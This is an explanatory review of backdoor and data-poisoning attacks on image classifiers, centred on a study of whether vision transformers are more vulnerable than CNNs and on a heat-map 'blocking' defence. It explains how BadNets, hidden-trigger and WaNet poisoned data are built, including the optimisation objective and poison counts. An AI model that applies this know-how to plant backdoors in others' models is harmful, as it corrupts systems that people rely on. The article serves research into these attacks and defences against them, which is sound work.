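# Backdoor attacks on vision transformers: the work of Aniruddha Saha and colleagues

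## Backdoor attacks and the group's 2019 attack on convolutional networks

A backdoor attack tampers with an image classifier's training so that the finished model labels ordinary pictures correctly but gives a wrong answer chosen by the attacker when a particular signal, the trigger, appears in the picture. By 2017 researchers had shown that such attacks work on convolutional networks, for years the standard design for image recognition. Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, showed that they also work on the vision transformer, a newer design that processes images quite differently. The group also looked at heat maps, which estimate how much each region of an image contributed to the model's prediction. The heat map often highlights the trigger in a transformer but tends to miss it in a convolutional network. Based on this, the group tried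 a simple defence for transformers, covering the spot that the heat map marks as most important and classifying the image again, which blocked many of the attacks.

The transformer study's experiments build on an attack that three of its five authors designed for convolutional networks in 2019. Much of the study's set-up comes directly from that attack.

### Poisoned data and triggers

An image classifier learns from thousands or millions of pictures, each labeled with its class. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until its output mostly matches the labels. Anyone who can add examples to the training set therefore has some influence over the finished model. Data poisoning is the deliberate use of that influence. It is a realistic worry because people who train models often collect large numbers of images from the web without inspecting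 them.

Ordinary poisoning makes a model worse overall, so its owner may notice. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a review by Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), distinguishes backdoors from ordinary poisoning because a backdoored model keeps its accuracy on clean images. Developers usually check a classifier before deployment by measuring its accuracy on images held back from training. Those images don't contain the trigger, so a good score doesn't show how the model behaves when the trigger appears.

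The best-known version of the attack comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). They considered a user who pays someone else to train a network, or downloads a trained one, and accepts it only if it scores well on a private test set. They pasted the trigger onto some training images, changed the labels of those images to the class they wanted, and trained the network on a mixture of altered and unaltered images. With handwritten digits and a single bright pixel as the trigger, the backdoored networks' error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a normally trained network. With American traffic signs, the trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored network's average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a normally trained network, and it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square on them as speed-limit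 signs. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Gu and colleagues explained why a backdoor is possible by describing a hypothetical pair of networks, one that classifies the image and one that only detects the trigger, with a final stage in which the detector can overrule the classifier. The attacker can't add a second network to the user's model, but training on poisoned data produces weights that let a single network do both jobs. In the digit networks, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that responded specifically to the trigger.

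A weakness of BadNets is that anyone who looks through the training data can spot the poisoned images, because they visibly contain the trigger and have the wrong label. For example, a stop sign with a yellow square on it is labeled "speed limit".

### How the two kinds of network process an image

A convolutional network (CNN) builds its features with filters, which are small grids of weights that it slides across the image, doing the same computation at every position. Each neuron depends only on a small region of the layer below it. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into larger shapes. The network combines information from opposite corners of the image only after many layers.

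The vision transformer (ViT) of Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, drops nearly all of this built-in structure. It borrows the transformer, a design from language processing, and treats pieces of an image the way a language model treats words:

1. The model cuts the image into square patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 196 of them.
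2. It flattens each patch into a list of numbers, multiplies that list by a learned matrix, and adds a learned code for the patch's position. The result is a token.
3. It puts one extra token at the front of the sequence, the class token, which corresponds to no patch.
4. The sequence passes through a stack of layers that use self-attention. In self-attention each token takes in a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, and the model computes the weights afresh for every image from the tokens themselves.
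5. A final layer predicts the class from the class token alone.

In a vision transformer, any patch can directly affect any other patch or the class token from the first layer. The model has to learn from data even which patches are neighbours. A trigger of 30 by 30 pixels touches between four and nine of the 196 patches, and nothing in the architecture caps the weight that the class token can give them. Transformers might therefore be easier to backdoor than CNNs, but this is a guess that the results for CNNs don't confirm or rule out.

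### The idea behind the hidden trigger

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, first posted in 2019, set out to make poisoned images that would survive inspection. Their attack targets transfer learning, a very common practice. The victim downloads a network already trained on a large collection, gathers some images from the web, and retrains the end of the network for a new task. The attacker has left poisoned images on the web for the victim to gather. These images are all correctly labeled and do not show the trigger.

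The attack exploits the gap between how an image looks and how a network represents it. Just before its last layer, a network has turned the image into a list of numbers, its features. Two pictures can look nothing alike and still have nearly the same features. The attacker therefore searches for a picture that looks like the target class (the class that the attacker wants as the wrong answer) but has the features of a source-class picture (the class the attacker wants misread) with the trigger on it:

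$$\min_{z}\ \|f(z)-f(\tilde{s})\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z-t\|_\infty < \varepsilon$$

One of the group's class pairs was mountain bike and iPod, so take that as the example.

- $t$ is an ordinary photograph from the target class, an iPod.
- $s$ is a photograph from the source class, a mountain bike, and $\tilde{s}$ is the same photograph with the trigger pasted on.
- $z$ is the poisoned image that the attacker is constructing.
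- $f$ is the part of the network that turns an image into features, so $\|f(z)-f(\tilde{s})\|_2^2$ is the squared distance between the features of the poisoned image and those of the triggered bike.
- $\|z-t\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value between the iPod photograph and the poisoned image. It has to stay below the small number $\varepsilon$, so that $z$ still looks like the iPod.

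The poisoned image then goes into the training set under the label "iPod", which is true as far as anyone can see.

Training on $z$ can affect how the model classifies triggered bikes because the last layer uses only an image's features, not its pixels. In the two-class case, it computes a score $w \cdot f(x) + b$ from the features $f(x)$, where $w$ and $b$ are its weights. The sign of the score decides the class, so the boundary between the classes is flat in feature space. The scores of $z$ and $\tilde{s}$ can differ by at most $\|w\| \cdot \|f(z)-f(\tilde{s})\|$, so if the two images have nearly the same features, they get nearly the same score, even if they look very different.

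At the start of training, a clean model puts triggered bikes on the bike side of the boundary, since a bike with a small coloured square on it still looks like a bike. The poisoned image has almost the same features as a triggered bike, so it lands on the bike side too. But it is labelled "iPod", so this counts as an error, and training shifts the boundary until the poisoned image is on the iPod side. The triggered bikes nearby end up on that side with it, even though the trigger's pixels never appeared in the training data. Ordinary bikes have somewhat different features and mostly stay on the bike side.

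A single poisoned image made from one bike would make the network misclassify little more than that bike with the trigger in the same position. Saha and colleagues therefore optimised a set of poisoned images together, against a constantly changing sample of source images with the trigger in random places. They aimed to spread the poisoned images over the region of feature space that triggered source images occupy, which is how the attack also works on photographs the attacker never had.

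The argument assumes that $f$ stays fixed. If the victim also retrains earlier layers, the features change, and $z$ and $\tilde{s}$ may no longer be close together.

### Results on convolutional networks

Saha and colleagues ran their main tests on AlexNet, a CNN from 2012, with ten randomly chosen pairs of classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For each pair they trained only the last layer, to tell the two classes apart. The poisoned models classified 98.2% of clean images correctly, but only 43.7% of source images with the trigger, a coloured square covering less than 2% of the picture. Models trained without poison classified 99.3% of clean images and 98.7% of source images with the trigger correctly, so the square has almost no effect without the poisoning. Results varied a lot between pairs, with a standard deviation of about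 15 points.

Hiding the trigger weakened the attack surprisingly little. With 100 poisoned images per pair, accuracy on triggered source images fell to 42.4% under BadNets and 43.7% under the hidden attack. With 400, it fell to 22.3% and 21.4%, respectively. The size of the trigger mattered much more than $\varepsilon$, the limit on pixel changes. Halving the trigger's side to 15 pixels left accuracy at 63.0%, and doubling it to 60 pixels cut accuracy to 11.8%, although a square that large sometimes covers the object itself. Halving or doubling $\varepsilon$ changed accuracy by less than three points.

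A two-class task is an easy test of the attack because a triggered image can be misclassified in only one way. With more classes, the natural measure is the attack success rate, the share of source-class test images that the model assigns to the target class once the trigger is added. In a 20-class task, the rate was 69.3%. It fell to 30.7% when the attacker tried to redirect images of *any* class to the target, well above the 5% expected by chance. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the rate was 36% with 400 poisoned images, 49.2% with 600 and 63.4% with 1,000. The 600-image result is the most comparable to the later transformer experiments, which also used 1,000 classes and 600 poisoned images per source-target pair.

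The attack still worked when the group trained more of the network, but it lost a good part of its effect, as the argument about $f$ predicts. For this test, the group built the poisoned images from the features of an earlier layer. Accuracy on triggered source images was 50.4% when they trained only the last layer and 64.6% when they retrained the last three layers from scratch.

Saha and colleagues also tried one defence, a 2018 method called spectral signatures, which removes images whose features stand out along the direction in which a class varies most. They made the task easier by specifying which class contained the poisoned images. For each of the ten pairs, the defence removed 135 images from a class of 800 clean and 100 poisoned ones. It removed no poisoned images in eight pairs, and 55 and 8 in the other two. Removing 135 images at random would have caught about 15 poisoned ones,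 so the defence did worse than chance in nine of the ten pairs. By its measure, the poisoned images in those pairs looked more typical of the class than many clean ones. Because this was a test of only one defence, it doesn't show that the attack is hard to stop in general.

The attack succeeded less often in independent tests. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, reran it on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images. They measured 69% success in a set-up close to the original, but as low as 18% on ResNet-18, a more modern CNN. They then built a standardised benchmark with a tighter limit on pixel changes, a smaller trigger, and a network pretrained on data separate from the victim's. On this benchmark, the hidden-trigger attack succeeded 10% of the time or less, and under 3% when the victim trained the whole network from scratch. Souri,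 Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, got hidden triggers to work against training from scratch with a different method, which matches the direction of training updates instead of features.

I read the 2019 numbers as evidence about a fairly specific situation, in which the attacker knows the pretrained network and the victim leaves most of it unchanged.

### From the 2019 attack to the transformer study

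The transformer study reuses the hidden-trigger attack, along with its ten pairs of ImageNet classes, its 30-by-30-pixel trigger, and the practice of training only the last layer. This makes the new results easier to compare with the old ones. It also means that the study tests transformers under conditions that suit the attack, so the results may not hold for a transformer whose owner retrains every layer.

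In the meantime, members of the group worked on related problems. In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) detected backdoored CNNs without needing the training data, by feeding each network a few specially optimised images and running a small classifier on its outputs. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) reused the 2019 triggers against models that learn from unlabelled images. They planted a backdoor by poisoning 0.5% of those images, and neutralised it by training a new model to imitate the poisoned one on clean data.

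Subramanya and colleagues posted the transformer preprint on 16 June 2022. Its authors are, in order, Akshayvarun Subramanya, Aniruddha Saha, Soroush Abbasi Koohpayegani, Ajinkya Tejankar and Hamed Pirsiavash, of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and the University of California, Davis. A university repository also holds a manuscript titled *Are vision transformers more robust than CNNs for Backdoor attacks?*, whose abstract is close to that of the version published at WACV, a computer vision conference. That version, *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues, 2024), replaced the original yes-or-no question with a comparison of architectures. It added a third attack, WaNet, which warps the whole image slightly instead of pasting a square on it, and another architecture, ResMLP, which has no self-attention.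 The five authors are the same, but Koohpayegani is now second and Saha third, with a note that the two contributed equally. The preprint and the 2024 paper link to the same public code repository, and the code for the 2019 attack is also public.

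## Testing whether vision transformers can be backdoored

In the transformer study's main experiment, Subramanya and colleagues simulated a user adapting a pretrained model. They took pretrained image models and retrained only the last layer, for ten passes over the training images of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The attacker added 600 poisoned images for one source-target pair. The group repeated this for each of the ten pairs from 2019 and averaged the results.

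The 600 poisoned images are only 0.05% of the training set, but they all carry the label of the target class, "iPod". An ImageNet class has about 1,300 images, so the attacker supplies roughly a third of the images labeled "iPod". The poisoned share of the whole training set is also a poor measure of an attacker's effort. When Schwarzschild and colleagues held that share at 1% and varied the size of the training set, success rates changed a lot, with no consistent trend.

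### Results for ViT-Base

Both of the preprint's attacks worked on ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer with about 86 million parameters. The clean model classified 79.09% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, and the model with the hidden-trigger backdoor classified 79.04% correctly. The difference, about 25 images in 50,000, is too small for an owner to notice.

When the group pasted the trigger on source-class images, the backdoored model assigned 61.4% of them to the target class, classified 21.4% correctly and put the rest in other classes. With BadNets, the attack success rate was 69.6% and clean accuracy was 78.79%. The success rate on clean models was 0%, so the trigger does not cause these errors without the poisoning. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, also found vision transformers vulnerable to existing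 backdoor attacks.

### Differences between architectures

The group also ran the hidden-trigger attack on five other models. VGG16, ResNet18 and ResNet50 are CNNs from 2014 and 2015. CaiT is a deeper vision transformer with extra layers at the end that update only the class token, using information from the patches. PatchConv is mostly a CNN, but it ends with an attention block that combines information from different positions in the image, whereas a ResNet averages it. The group counts PatchConv as a transformer in the preprint.

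The attack succeeded 34.8% of the time on ResNet50, 38.4% on PatchConv, 41.8% on ResNet18, 55.0% on VGG16 and 83.9% on CaiT. In the 2024 paper, CaiT's attack success rate is 81.6% and its clean accuracy is 82.3% instead of 85.3%, so the group apparently reran or corrected that experiment.

For four of the models, the preprint also gives the success rate (%) for each pair:

| Source and target | ViT-Base | ResNet50 | ResNet18 | PatchConv |
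|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot, Australian terrier | 56 | 6 | 22 | 58 |
| Lighter, bee | 58 | 52 | 34 | 64 |
| Theater curtain, plunger | 82 | 52 | 32 | 42 |
| Unicycle, partridge | 70 | 30 | 46 | 32 |
| Mountain bike, iPod | 68 | 42 | 62 | 28 |
| Coffeepot, deerhound | 52 | 20 | 36 | 34 |
| Can opener, cockatoo | 32 | 18 | 42 | 6 |
| Hotdog, toyshop | 60 | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| Electric locomotive, tiger beetle | 84 | 28 | 48 | 80 |
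| Wing, goblet | 52 | 40 | 54 | 22 |

Each rate comes from about 50 validation images, so small differences mean little. The rates vary widely between pairs, from 32% to 84% for ViT-Base and from 6% to 80% for PatchConv. The comparison between ViT-Base and ResNet50 is still fairly convincing, because ViT-Base has the higher rate in nine of the ten pairs and ties in the other. That would rarely happen by chance if the two models were equally vulnerable. ViT-Base also has a higher rate than ResNet18 in eight of the ten pairs.

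Transformers are not uniformly more vulnerable than CNNs. VGG16 comes within seven points of ViT-Base, and PatchConv is less vulnerable than two of the three CNNs. VGG16 and ResNet50, both CNNs, differ by 20 points, not much less than the 27 points between ViT-Base and ResNet50. AlexNet, the even older CNN used in the 2019 study, had a rate of 49.2% with the same number of poisoned images and classes.

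The CNNs are also several years older than the transformers. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, criticized comparisons of other kinds of robustness for the same mismatch. When they included ConvNeXt, a CNN that borrows much of its design and training from transformers, they found that neither architecture was clearly more robust. Saha's group did not test a CNN of that generation.

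### A warped image and a model without attention

The 2024 paper widens the comparison with the WaNet attack and the ResMLP architecture.

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, used a slight warp as the trigger so that people would not see it. The attacker lays a coarse grid of points over the picture, gives each point a small random shift, and interpolates between the points to get a smooth shift for every pixel. The attacker applies this same warp to all poisoned images, which carry the target label, and later to all attacked images. Training also includes images with other random warps and correct labels, so that the network learns to respond to this particular warp and not to distortion in general. In a test, human viewers mistook 38.6% of the warped images for clean ones, compared with 8.7% of images with a pasted patch.

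*ResMLP* (Touvron, Bojanowski and Caron, 2021) keeps the vision transformer's patches but replaces self-attention with a linear layer, which moves information between patches using learned weights that stay the same for every image. It also has no class token and instead averages the patches at the end.

Subramanya and colleagues measured these success rates (%), again with only the last layer retrained:

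| Model | BadNets | Hidden trigger | WaNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 63.0 | 55.0 | 12.8 | 43.6 |
| ResNet18 | 56.2 | 41.8 | 26.0 | 41.3 |
| ResNet50 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 32.2 | 39.8 |
| ViT-Base | 69.6 | 61.4 | 41.8 | 57.6 |
| CaiT | 68.7 | 81.6 | 29.3 | 59.9 |
| PatchConv | 46.2 | 38.4 | 35.4 | 40.0 |
| ResMLP | 27.0 | 23.2 | 27.8 | 26.0 |

ResMLP has by far the lowest average, and its rate hardly depends on the attack. Its advantage is much larger under the two attacks that use a coloured square. Under WaNet, it has a lower rate than four of the other six models, but VGG16 and ResNet18 have lower rates than it does.

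The paper describes ViT as the least robust architecture in its abstract but acknowledges in its discussion that CaiT has a higher average attack success rate. CaiT's average is higher only because of the hidden-trigger attack. ViT-Base has the highest rate under BadNets, by about one percentage point, and under WaNet.

WaNet did much worse here than in Nguyen and Tran's own tests, where it succeeded nearly 100% of the time. In those tests, the attacker controlled the whole training process and poisoned 10% of the images. When the rest of the model is frozen, the last layer can learn to detect the warp only if the existing features respond to it.

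I would also put less weight on the WaNet column because its clean accuracies are odd. The ResMLP poisoned with WaNet classified 77.8% of clean images correctly, compared with 74.8% for the unpoisoned one. ViT-Base also gained almost two points. Six hundred mislabelled images shouldn't improve a model, so those runs probably differed in something besides the poison.

### Is attention the cause?

The group's explanation for ResMLP's low rates is that self-attention lets a few tokens dominate the prediction. Consider how the class token collects information from the image. In a simplified form, with one attention operation, it receives

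$$\sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

- $v_j$ is the information that token $j$ passes on.
- $q$ is a list of $d$ numbers that the model computes from the class token, and $k_j$ is a list of the same length that it computes from token $j$.
- $a_j$ is the weight of token $j$. The weights add up to 1.

If the patches under the trigger produce a large $q \cdot k_j$, their combined weight approaches 1 and the weights of all other patches approach 0. In ResMLP the corresponding sum is $\sum_j A_{ij} x_j$, where $x_j$ is the content of patch $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is a weight that does not depend on the image, so a trigger can't raise its own weight. This is a reason to expect lower attack success rates on ResMLP, but not a guarantee, because a trigger could still have a large effect by making $x_j$ large.

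ResMLP differs from a vision transformer in several ways, so the group ran a more controlled test. They replaced the self-attention in ViT-Small with ResMLP's layers and kept the class token, position codes and normalisation. They trained both versions from scratch on clean ImageNet images, then attacked them in the usual way, retraining only the last layer. The swap lowered the average attack success rate from 50.9% to 37.4%. The rate fell from 69.0% to 54.4% under BadNets, from 56.2% to 37.4% under the hidden-trigger attack, and from 27.4% to 20.4% under WaNet.

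This is the best evidence in the study that attention matters, but it has some problems.

Swapping out attention also lowered the model's clean accuracy, from 78.2% to 72.7%. The swapped model is probably smaller too, since Touvron and colleagues list 22 million parameters for ViT-Small and 15 million for the smallest ResMLP. A weaker model may be worse at learning everything, including the trigger. *BadVim* (2024) describes a similar comparison for a different family of image models, which relate patches through a state-space module. A model without the module resisted backdoors better than one with it, and *BadVim* attributes this to the module's role in fitting the data. The same could be true of attention. However, accuracy is a poor predictor of vulnerability across the seven architectures. PatchConv, for example, is among the most accurate but has one of the lower attack success rates.

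The swap also leaves part of ResMLP's advantage unexplained. Without attention, ViT-Small's average of 37.4% is close to that of the ResNets but still 11 points above ResMLP's. How a model combines its patches at the end may explain some of the rest, though the group did not test this. The trigger touches at most nine of 196 patches, so a plain average gives those patches less than 5% of the weight. ResMLP and both ResNets use a plain average, while ViT-Base and CaiT do not.

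If the explanation based on a few dominant tokens is right, having attention should matter much less when the trigger covers the whole image, because then no small group of patches contains it. The results only partly fit this. The swap lowered the success rate by fewer points for WaNet than for the other attacks, but WaNet's rate was low to begin with. In relative terms, it fell by about a quarter, compared with a fifth for BadNets and a third for hidden triggers. In the supplement to the 2024 paper, the group also tried an attack that blends a "Hello Kitty" pattern into the image. It succeeded 86.0% of the time on ViT-Base and 62.0% on ResMLP, a gap of 24 points even though the trigger wasn't confined to a small square. The paper's other suggestion, that transformers preserve fine detail from the image deep into the network, would fit these results better, but the group ran no experiment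 to distinguish the two explanations.

### Differences in pretraining

Most of the models in the comparison were trained with different recipes, and this can matter more than architecture. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, compared a small vision transformer with ResNet50, a CNN, under an attack that pastes optimised texture patches onto test images. The transformer kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet50 only 19.7%. They then retrained ResNet50 with two of the transformer's data augmentations, one that distorts training images at random and one that pastes pieces of training images into each other. Its accuracy under attack rose to 52.4%, higher than the transformer's.

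That attack involves no poisoning, and the group argues in the 2024 paper that its own analysis is fundamentally different because training on poisoned data produces an entirely new model. I don't find this convincing for the main experiments, where only the last layer is new. The features it uses all come from pretraining, including any sensitivity to small coloured squares that the original recipe produced. The group's other reply is stronger. We can learn something about architecture by comparing transformer-like models that share augmentations and a training framework, and Touvron and colleagues did train ResMLP largely with a standard transformer recipe.

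Research on other kinds of robustness is another reason to be careful about crediting or blaming attention. Bai and colleagues concluded that self-attention helps models cope with unusual images, such as stylised or corrupted ones. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) later identified several helpful features of transformers other than attention.

Pinto and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the backdoor setting. They trained models on pairs of pictures, a handwritten digit next to a photograph of a car or truck, where either picture was enough to determine the label. Nearly all the models, both CNNs and transformers, relied on the digit and ignored the photograph. When the digit was random, their accuracy fell to about 50%, or chance. Like the digit, a backdoor trigger is an easy cue, so this result suggests that both kinds of model will use a trigger if it helps them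 predict the training labels.

### Frozen features and training from scratch

If the pretrained features largely determine how well an attack works, their sensitivity to the trigger should be directly measurable. To measure it, the group pasted triggers on half of the ImageNet images and trained a linear classifier to tell from a model's features whether an image had one. The classifier was most accurate on ViT's features, which fits ViT's high attack success rate.

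The supplement is inconsistent about the other models. According to its text, ResMLP has the lowest accuracy, while VGG16 has relatively high accuracy and a lower attack success rate. According to the caption of the corresponding figure, VGG16 has the lowest accuracy and one of the highest success rates. The caption is right about the success rate, at least for BadNets and hidden triggers, but that doesn't show which statement about accuracy is correct. The group did not consider the test conclusive either.

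ResMLP's advantage shrinks when the features are no longer frozen. In a smaller experiment with five class pairs, the group trained ViT-Small and ResMLP from scratch for 50 epochs on data poisoned with BadNets. The attack succeeded 98.4% of the time on ViT-Small and 89.2% on ResMLP, compared with 69.0% and 27.0% with frozen features. ResMLP can evidently learn a backdoor quite well when its features are trained on poisoned data. I therefore think "robust" is too strong a word for it, even though it remained somewhat harder to attack.

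When the attacker used BadNets to redirect images from five source classes to one target class, the attack succeeded 59.0% of the time on ViT-Base and 21.4% on ResMLP. The gap between the two models was about as wide as with a single source class.

Unlike BadNets, the hidden trigger attack relies on features that the attacker knows and that don't change. Souri and colleagues tested it on three CNNs trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned. It succeeded 4.1% of the time on average, while their own method, Sleeper Agent, succeeded 80.5% of the time. On ImageNet, Sleeper Agent succeeded 44% of the time on ResNet18 with 0.05% of the images poisoned, the same share as in the transformer study. The transformer study used only BadNets in its from-scratch experiment, so it leaves open whether an attacker could plant a hidden trigger in a transformer that the victim trains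 from scratch.

Even a victim who does freeze the features may be safer than the main results suggest. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the hidden-trigger attack succeeded less than 20% of the time when the attacker built the poisoned images on one architecture and the victim used another. They also pointed out that the 2019 tests weren't proper transfer learning, because the victim's data overlapped with the pretraining data. The attack did worse when they kept the two separate. The same objection applies to at least some of the transformer experiments, such as those on ViT-Small, which had already been trained on ImageNet when the group retrained its last layer on the same dataset.

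## Finding the trigger with heat maps and covering it

If a few patches dominate a transformer's prediction, a heat map of that prediction should highlight them. Subramanya and colleagues tested this on models they had backdoored with the hidden-trigger attack. They expected the trigger to be harder to find than with BadNets, because the training images never show it and the model has less opportunity to associate it with the target class.

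### How the heat maps work

The group used different methods for the two kinds of network. For CNNs it mainly used Grad-CAM, a method from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. The last convolutional layer of a CNN produces a stack of feature maps, small grids that record how strongly each feature responds at each position. Grad-CAM works out how much each feature matters to a chosen class and adds up the feature maps with those weights:

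$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

- $y$ is the model's score for the class.
- $A^k_{ij}$ is the response of feature $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ is the number of positions.
- The derivative is the rate at which the score rises with that response, so $\alpha_k$ is the average effect of feature $k$ on the score.
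- $L_{ij}$ is the heat at that position. Negative values become zero, because the map is meant to show only evidence in favour of the class.

The heat map has the same resolution as the feature maps, 14 by 14 cells for VGG16, so it has to be enlarged to the size of the image.

A transformer already computes attention weights, but those in a late layer make a poor heat map of the image, because by then each token contains information from many patches. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout to trace that information back to the input. Rollout averages the several sets of attention weights, called heads, in each layer. It adds the identity matrix to each average, because every token also carries its own content forward through a shortcut around the attention, and then multiplies the matrices of all the layers together.

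Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small language model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn to measure its importance, and compared the results with the attention in the last layer. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. On a larger language model, where they used gradients to measure importance, neither correlated above 0.13. The reliability of a rollout map therefore depends on the model and on how importance is measured.

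Rollout also doesn't distinguish between classes. It estimates how much of each patch reaches the class token, whichever class that information supports. GradRollout, which the group took from Jacob Gildenblat's public code *vit-explain*, addresses this by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the class score:

$$\bar{A}_l = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\big(0,\ G_{l,h}\odot A_{l,h}\big), \qquad R = \hat{A}_L\,\hat{A}_{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}_1$$

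Here $A_{l,h}$ contains the attention weights of head $h$ in layer $l$, $G_{l,h}$ contains the derivatives of the class score with respect to those weights, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The matrix $\hat{A}_l$ is $\bar{A}_l$ plus the identity matrix, rescaled so that each row sums to 1. The class token's row of $R$ has one value for each patch, and these values form the heat map.

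### How well the maps locate the trigger

The group placed a square the size of the trigger at the hottest spot of the heat map for the predicted class. It then measured the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the square and the trigger share divided by the total area they cover. An IoU of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means they don't overlap.

Two 30-by-30 squares offset sideways by $d$ pixels have an IoU of $(30-d)/(30+d)$. A shift of about 11 pixels gives 0.47, the average for ViT-Base. The group doesn't give the distribution, so the average could also come from a mixture of near-perfect hits and complete misses.

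CaiT reached 0.66 and PatchConv 0.27. The CNNs had lower values, with 0.19 for VGG16, 0.07 for ResNet18 and 0.039 for ResNet50. A square placed at random would average about 0.015, so the ResNet maps were only a little better than random placement.

Coarse maps alone are not enough to explain this. The last feature maps of a ResNet have only 7 by 7 cells, each 32 pixels wide. If the peak were always in the cell containing the trigger's centre, the square would be off by at most 16 pixels in each direction, and the IoU would never fall below 0.12. The ResNet maps must therefore often peak in a different cell. VGG16's map is as fine as ViT-Base's, but it still had less than half the overlap.

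### The blocking defence

The defence uses the map as follows:

1. Classify the image.
2. Make the heat map for the predicted class.
3. Add up the heat within a sliding window, to find the hottest small region and not just the hottest point.
4. Cover that region with a black square.
5. Classify the image again and use the second prediction.

The defender doesn't know which images contain a trigger, so every image goes through all five steps.

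One attack, for example, aims to make ViT-Base classify electric locomotives as tiger beetles. It succeeded on 42 of the 50 triggered validation images (84%) without the defence and on three (6%) with it. Accuracy on clean locomotives rose slightly with the defence, from 88% to 92%. The defence did worst on mountain bikes and iPods, where the attack success rate fell from 68% to 30%.

These are the preprint's averages over all ten pairs (%):

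| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, blocking | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 61.4 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 76.9 |
| PatchConv | 38.4 | 14.4 | 80.3 | 76.0 |
| CaiT | 83.9 | 31.0 | 85.3 | 74.2 |
| VGG16 | 55.0 | 49.0 | 71.6 | 59.0 |
| ResNet18 | 41.8 | 42.6 | 66.7 | 55.4 |
| ResNet50 | 34.8 | 37.2 | 73.9 | 63.5 |

Blocking stopped most of the attacks on the three models with attention, but it was useless for the ResNets and nearly useless for VGG16. For some pairs, it made things worse. On ResNet50, it raised the attack's success rate for mountain bikes and iPods from 42% to 62% and lowered accuracy on clean mountain bikes from 74% to 38%. The black square was probably covering the bike and leaving the trigger visible. Blocking also doubled the success rate for hotdogs and toyshops on PatchConv, one of the models with attention,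 from 18% to 36%.

A higher IoU did not reliably mean a better defence. CaiT had the highest IoU, but of the three models with attention it also had the most attacks that still succeeded after blocking. Blocking removed just under two thirds of the successful attacks on both CaiT and PatchConv, even though PatchConv's IoU was much lower, so covering part of the trigger may often be enough.

Blocking lowered clean accuracy by about two points for ViT-Base, four for PatchConv and 11 for CaiT. In the 2024 paper, CaiT's results with blocking are the same, but the poisoned model's clean accuracy before blocking is 81.7%, so the drop is 7.5 points. The CNNs lost between 10 and 13 points, with almost no benefit. The group attributes the loss to covering important parts of clean images. Blocking would also lower the accuracy of a model that has no backdoor.

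Even if the defence stops the attack, the second prediction could still be wrong. With the defence on, the share of triggered images that ViT-Base classified correctly rose from 21.4% to 66.0%, not far below the 73.2% it achieved on clean images of the same classes under the same defence. The share rose from 44.8% to 67.0% on PatchConv and from 5.8% to 56.8% on CaiT.

### Blocking during training

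To reduce the loss of accuracy, the group also covered parts of the training images. For each image, it made a heat map for the labelled class and put a black square over the hottest region. The model then has to learn from the rest of the image, which should also make it depend less on small regions such as a trigger.

This helped a little with ViT-Base. When the group applied the blocking defence to the resulting model, accuracy on clean source-class images rose from 73.2% to 76.4%, and the attack success rate fell from 16.4% to 12.6%. Without the defence at test time, the success rate fell only from 61.4% to 59.0%.

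The 2024 paper adds a variant that only works with transformers. During training, the group deleted the tokens of the hottest region instead of painting over it, which saves computation and avoids training the model on unnatural black squares. The blocking defence reduced the attack success rate from 42.0% to 8.0%, while accuracy on clean source-class images fell from 88.3% to 82.7%.

These are the best results in the study, but they may not be comparable with the others. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so an average over ten source classes must be a multiple of 0.2%. The paper reports 88.33% and 82.67%, which are not multiples of 0.2%, so the group probably used a different number of pairs for this variant. Success rates vary so much between pairs that an easier set of pairs could explain some of the improvement.

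### Limits of the defence

The defender has to guess how large the trigger is. In the main experiments, the black square was the same size as the trigger. The group also tried squares from 10 to 70 pixels wide against a 30-pixel trigger. The 30-pixel square worked best, but the other sizes generally also kept the attack success rate below the undefended model's, and accuracy on clean source images changed little. A rough guess therefore seems good enough for a single small trigger. The group did not test images with two triggers, where a single square might cover only one.

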